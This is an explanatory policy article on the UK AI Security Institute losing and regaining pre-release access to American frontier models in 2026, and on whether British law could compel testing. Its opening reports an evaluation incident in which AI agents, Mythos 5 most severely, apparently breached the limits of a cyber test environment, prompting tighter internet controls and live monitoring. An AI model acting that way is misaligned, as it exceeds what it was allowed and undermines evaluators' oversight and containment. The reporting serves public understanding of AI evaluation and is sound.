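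The agents did this in 10 of 122 attempts at the same challenge, according to the AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* of 4 August. The institute contained the incident within about an hour of finding it. It later wrote in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) that Mythos 5 made the most severe attempt and that no real-world harm had resulted.

The AI Security Institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations until it had tightened control of internet access, begun monitoring tests as they ran, and reconsidered how it designed them. It said in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, that these changes were in place and that it could resume most evaluations that week. The National Cyber Security Centre had helped with the work.

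There are some reasons to suspect a connection. The accident involved a model from Anthropic, the first company to withhold a successor, and Mythos 5.1 was a cyber model with relaxed safeguards. The institute resumed its work less than two weeks before the reported reversal. An American official could reasonably have asked whether the British test environment was secure enough.

But no official seems to have made this argument, even anonymously, though it would have been easy to make. The institute pointed out that its accident was one of several across the sector, so American officials would have had trouble singling out the British. Theft was also a risk at the AI companies themselves. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's former chief scientist, told the Guardian in October that the companies' security would not stop an adversarial country from stealing their models. The accident may have made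 it easier to treat the British as a risk, but on the public evidence it did not cause the request.

Because of the accident, the institute went about eight weeks without its highest-risk cyber evaluations. That was much longer than the 17 days between reports of the White House's request and reports that it had been reversed. The institute's early September test of Astra fell within the eight weeks, so it presumably left out the most dangerous cyber tasks. Even with early access to Mythos 5.1, the institute could not have run its full set of tests before the launch.

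### The reversal in October

The British government did not protest in public. Andy Burnham, the Prime Minister, met Trump at the United Nations on 22 September, but it is unclear whether they discussed the institute. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, privately lobbied the Americans to restore the institute's access, according to the Telegraph's report of 11 October, which Butcher summarises.

The Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision, so developers could again share models with the British before release. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately reply when Reuters asked about it, according to The Straits Times. Butcher says the reinstated access covers Google DeepMind as well as OpenAI and Anthropic, the only two developers mentioned in the September reports. Either the request had gone to more developers than Politico knew, or the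 Telegraph was listing every leading developer that shares models with the institute.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that the institute regained access after 17 days, but that is the time between the two newspaper reports. The restriction probably lasted longer. Forty days before the reversal, Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 without a British test.

Narayan's lobbying is a plausible cause and the only one in the reports, but that account flatters the British government. The White House was also changing its position on AI safety more generally at the time. On 9 October, Trump's new AI task force said developers must report security incidents involving their models, which The Straits Times treated as part of a softer stance. ONCD may also have finished testing the September models, in which case the British would have been next in line anyway.

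It is unclear which American models the institute tested before their release later in October and in November. The reversal allowed developers to share models with the institute but did not require them to, and the institute does not report publicly on every model it tests. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, writing in mid-November, treated access as restored but warned that the institute could no longer count on it.

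The technical partnership seems to have survived the episode. On 12 October, the day after the Telegraph's report, the AI Security Institute named CAISI as one of the technical authorities it had worked with. There is no sign that CAISI asked for the restriction or could have prevented it. CAISI can offer cooperation to the British only in its own work. It could not make commitments for the White House, which had other agencies to run the tests it cared about most and could approach developers directly.

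### Could a British law compel access?

The UK institute had no power to require access to the models either, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that Parliament would have to pass a law to change this. Two bills in the autumn of 2026 touched on the subject, but neither would clearly have given the institute that power.

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, was due to present the UK Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September. According to Jones, it would ban anyone in Britain from developing superintelligent AI. The government would also have to monitor systems that might lead to it, and restrict them. Monitoring might in practice require access to unreleased models. But the most capable models come mainly from American companies, and the ban would not cover their work in the US. The campaign group ControlAI drafted the bill. It is a private member's bill, and few of these become law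 without the government's support.

The government supports the **Cyber Security and Resilience Bill**. In October Narayan planned to announce amendments that would tighten the rules on reporting AI-related security breaches, according to Butcher. The duties would fall on companies that run critical national infrastructure. They would help the government learn about attacks after they happened, but would not give the institute models to test before release.

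Ministers were not publicly proposing to go further, although Narayan planned to say in a speech on 12 October that AI developers could not be left to regulate themselves. The institute said the same day that it was not seeking to impose requirements on developers.

The case for a power to compel testing is that voluntary access failed under pressure. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on governments to "pace the frontier", and his company released a model that the British had not tested. If even a developer that wants more government involvement will leave out a tester because the US government prefers it, the institute can't plan its work around voluntary access. A law could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain. For a general release such as Opus 5.5, each week that the US delayed British testing would then cost the company sales, giving it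 a commercial reason to argue Britain's case to the White House.

The same condition would not have affected Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic was not offering that model in Britain. A company facing both a British law and an American export directive would also almost certainly obey the American one and release its model in Britain late or not at all. British users would then go without the model, and the institute would still not have tested it.

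Requiring companies by law to submit their models for testing could also make the institute's access worse. OpenAI voluntarily shared far more than finished models with the institute in 2025, but a company required by law to cooperate might hand over only the model. The US government had also already suspended the technology deal, partly over British digital regulation, so it would probably object to compulsory testing of American models too.

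A legal power would therefore help most against a company that was reluctant to cooperate for its own reasons. In September 2026 the obstacle was the US government, and lobbying seems to have helped more than a British statute could have.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest instead that the institute depend less on early access. They want it to support British companies that test AI systems, with its Inspect software as a possible industry standard. They also want it to take on research that others have neglected, such as ways to identify AI agents and trace what they do. The institute could continue all of this if developers stopped sharing unreleased models, but none of it would show ministers, before the next model's release, what that model could do.
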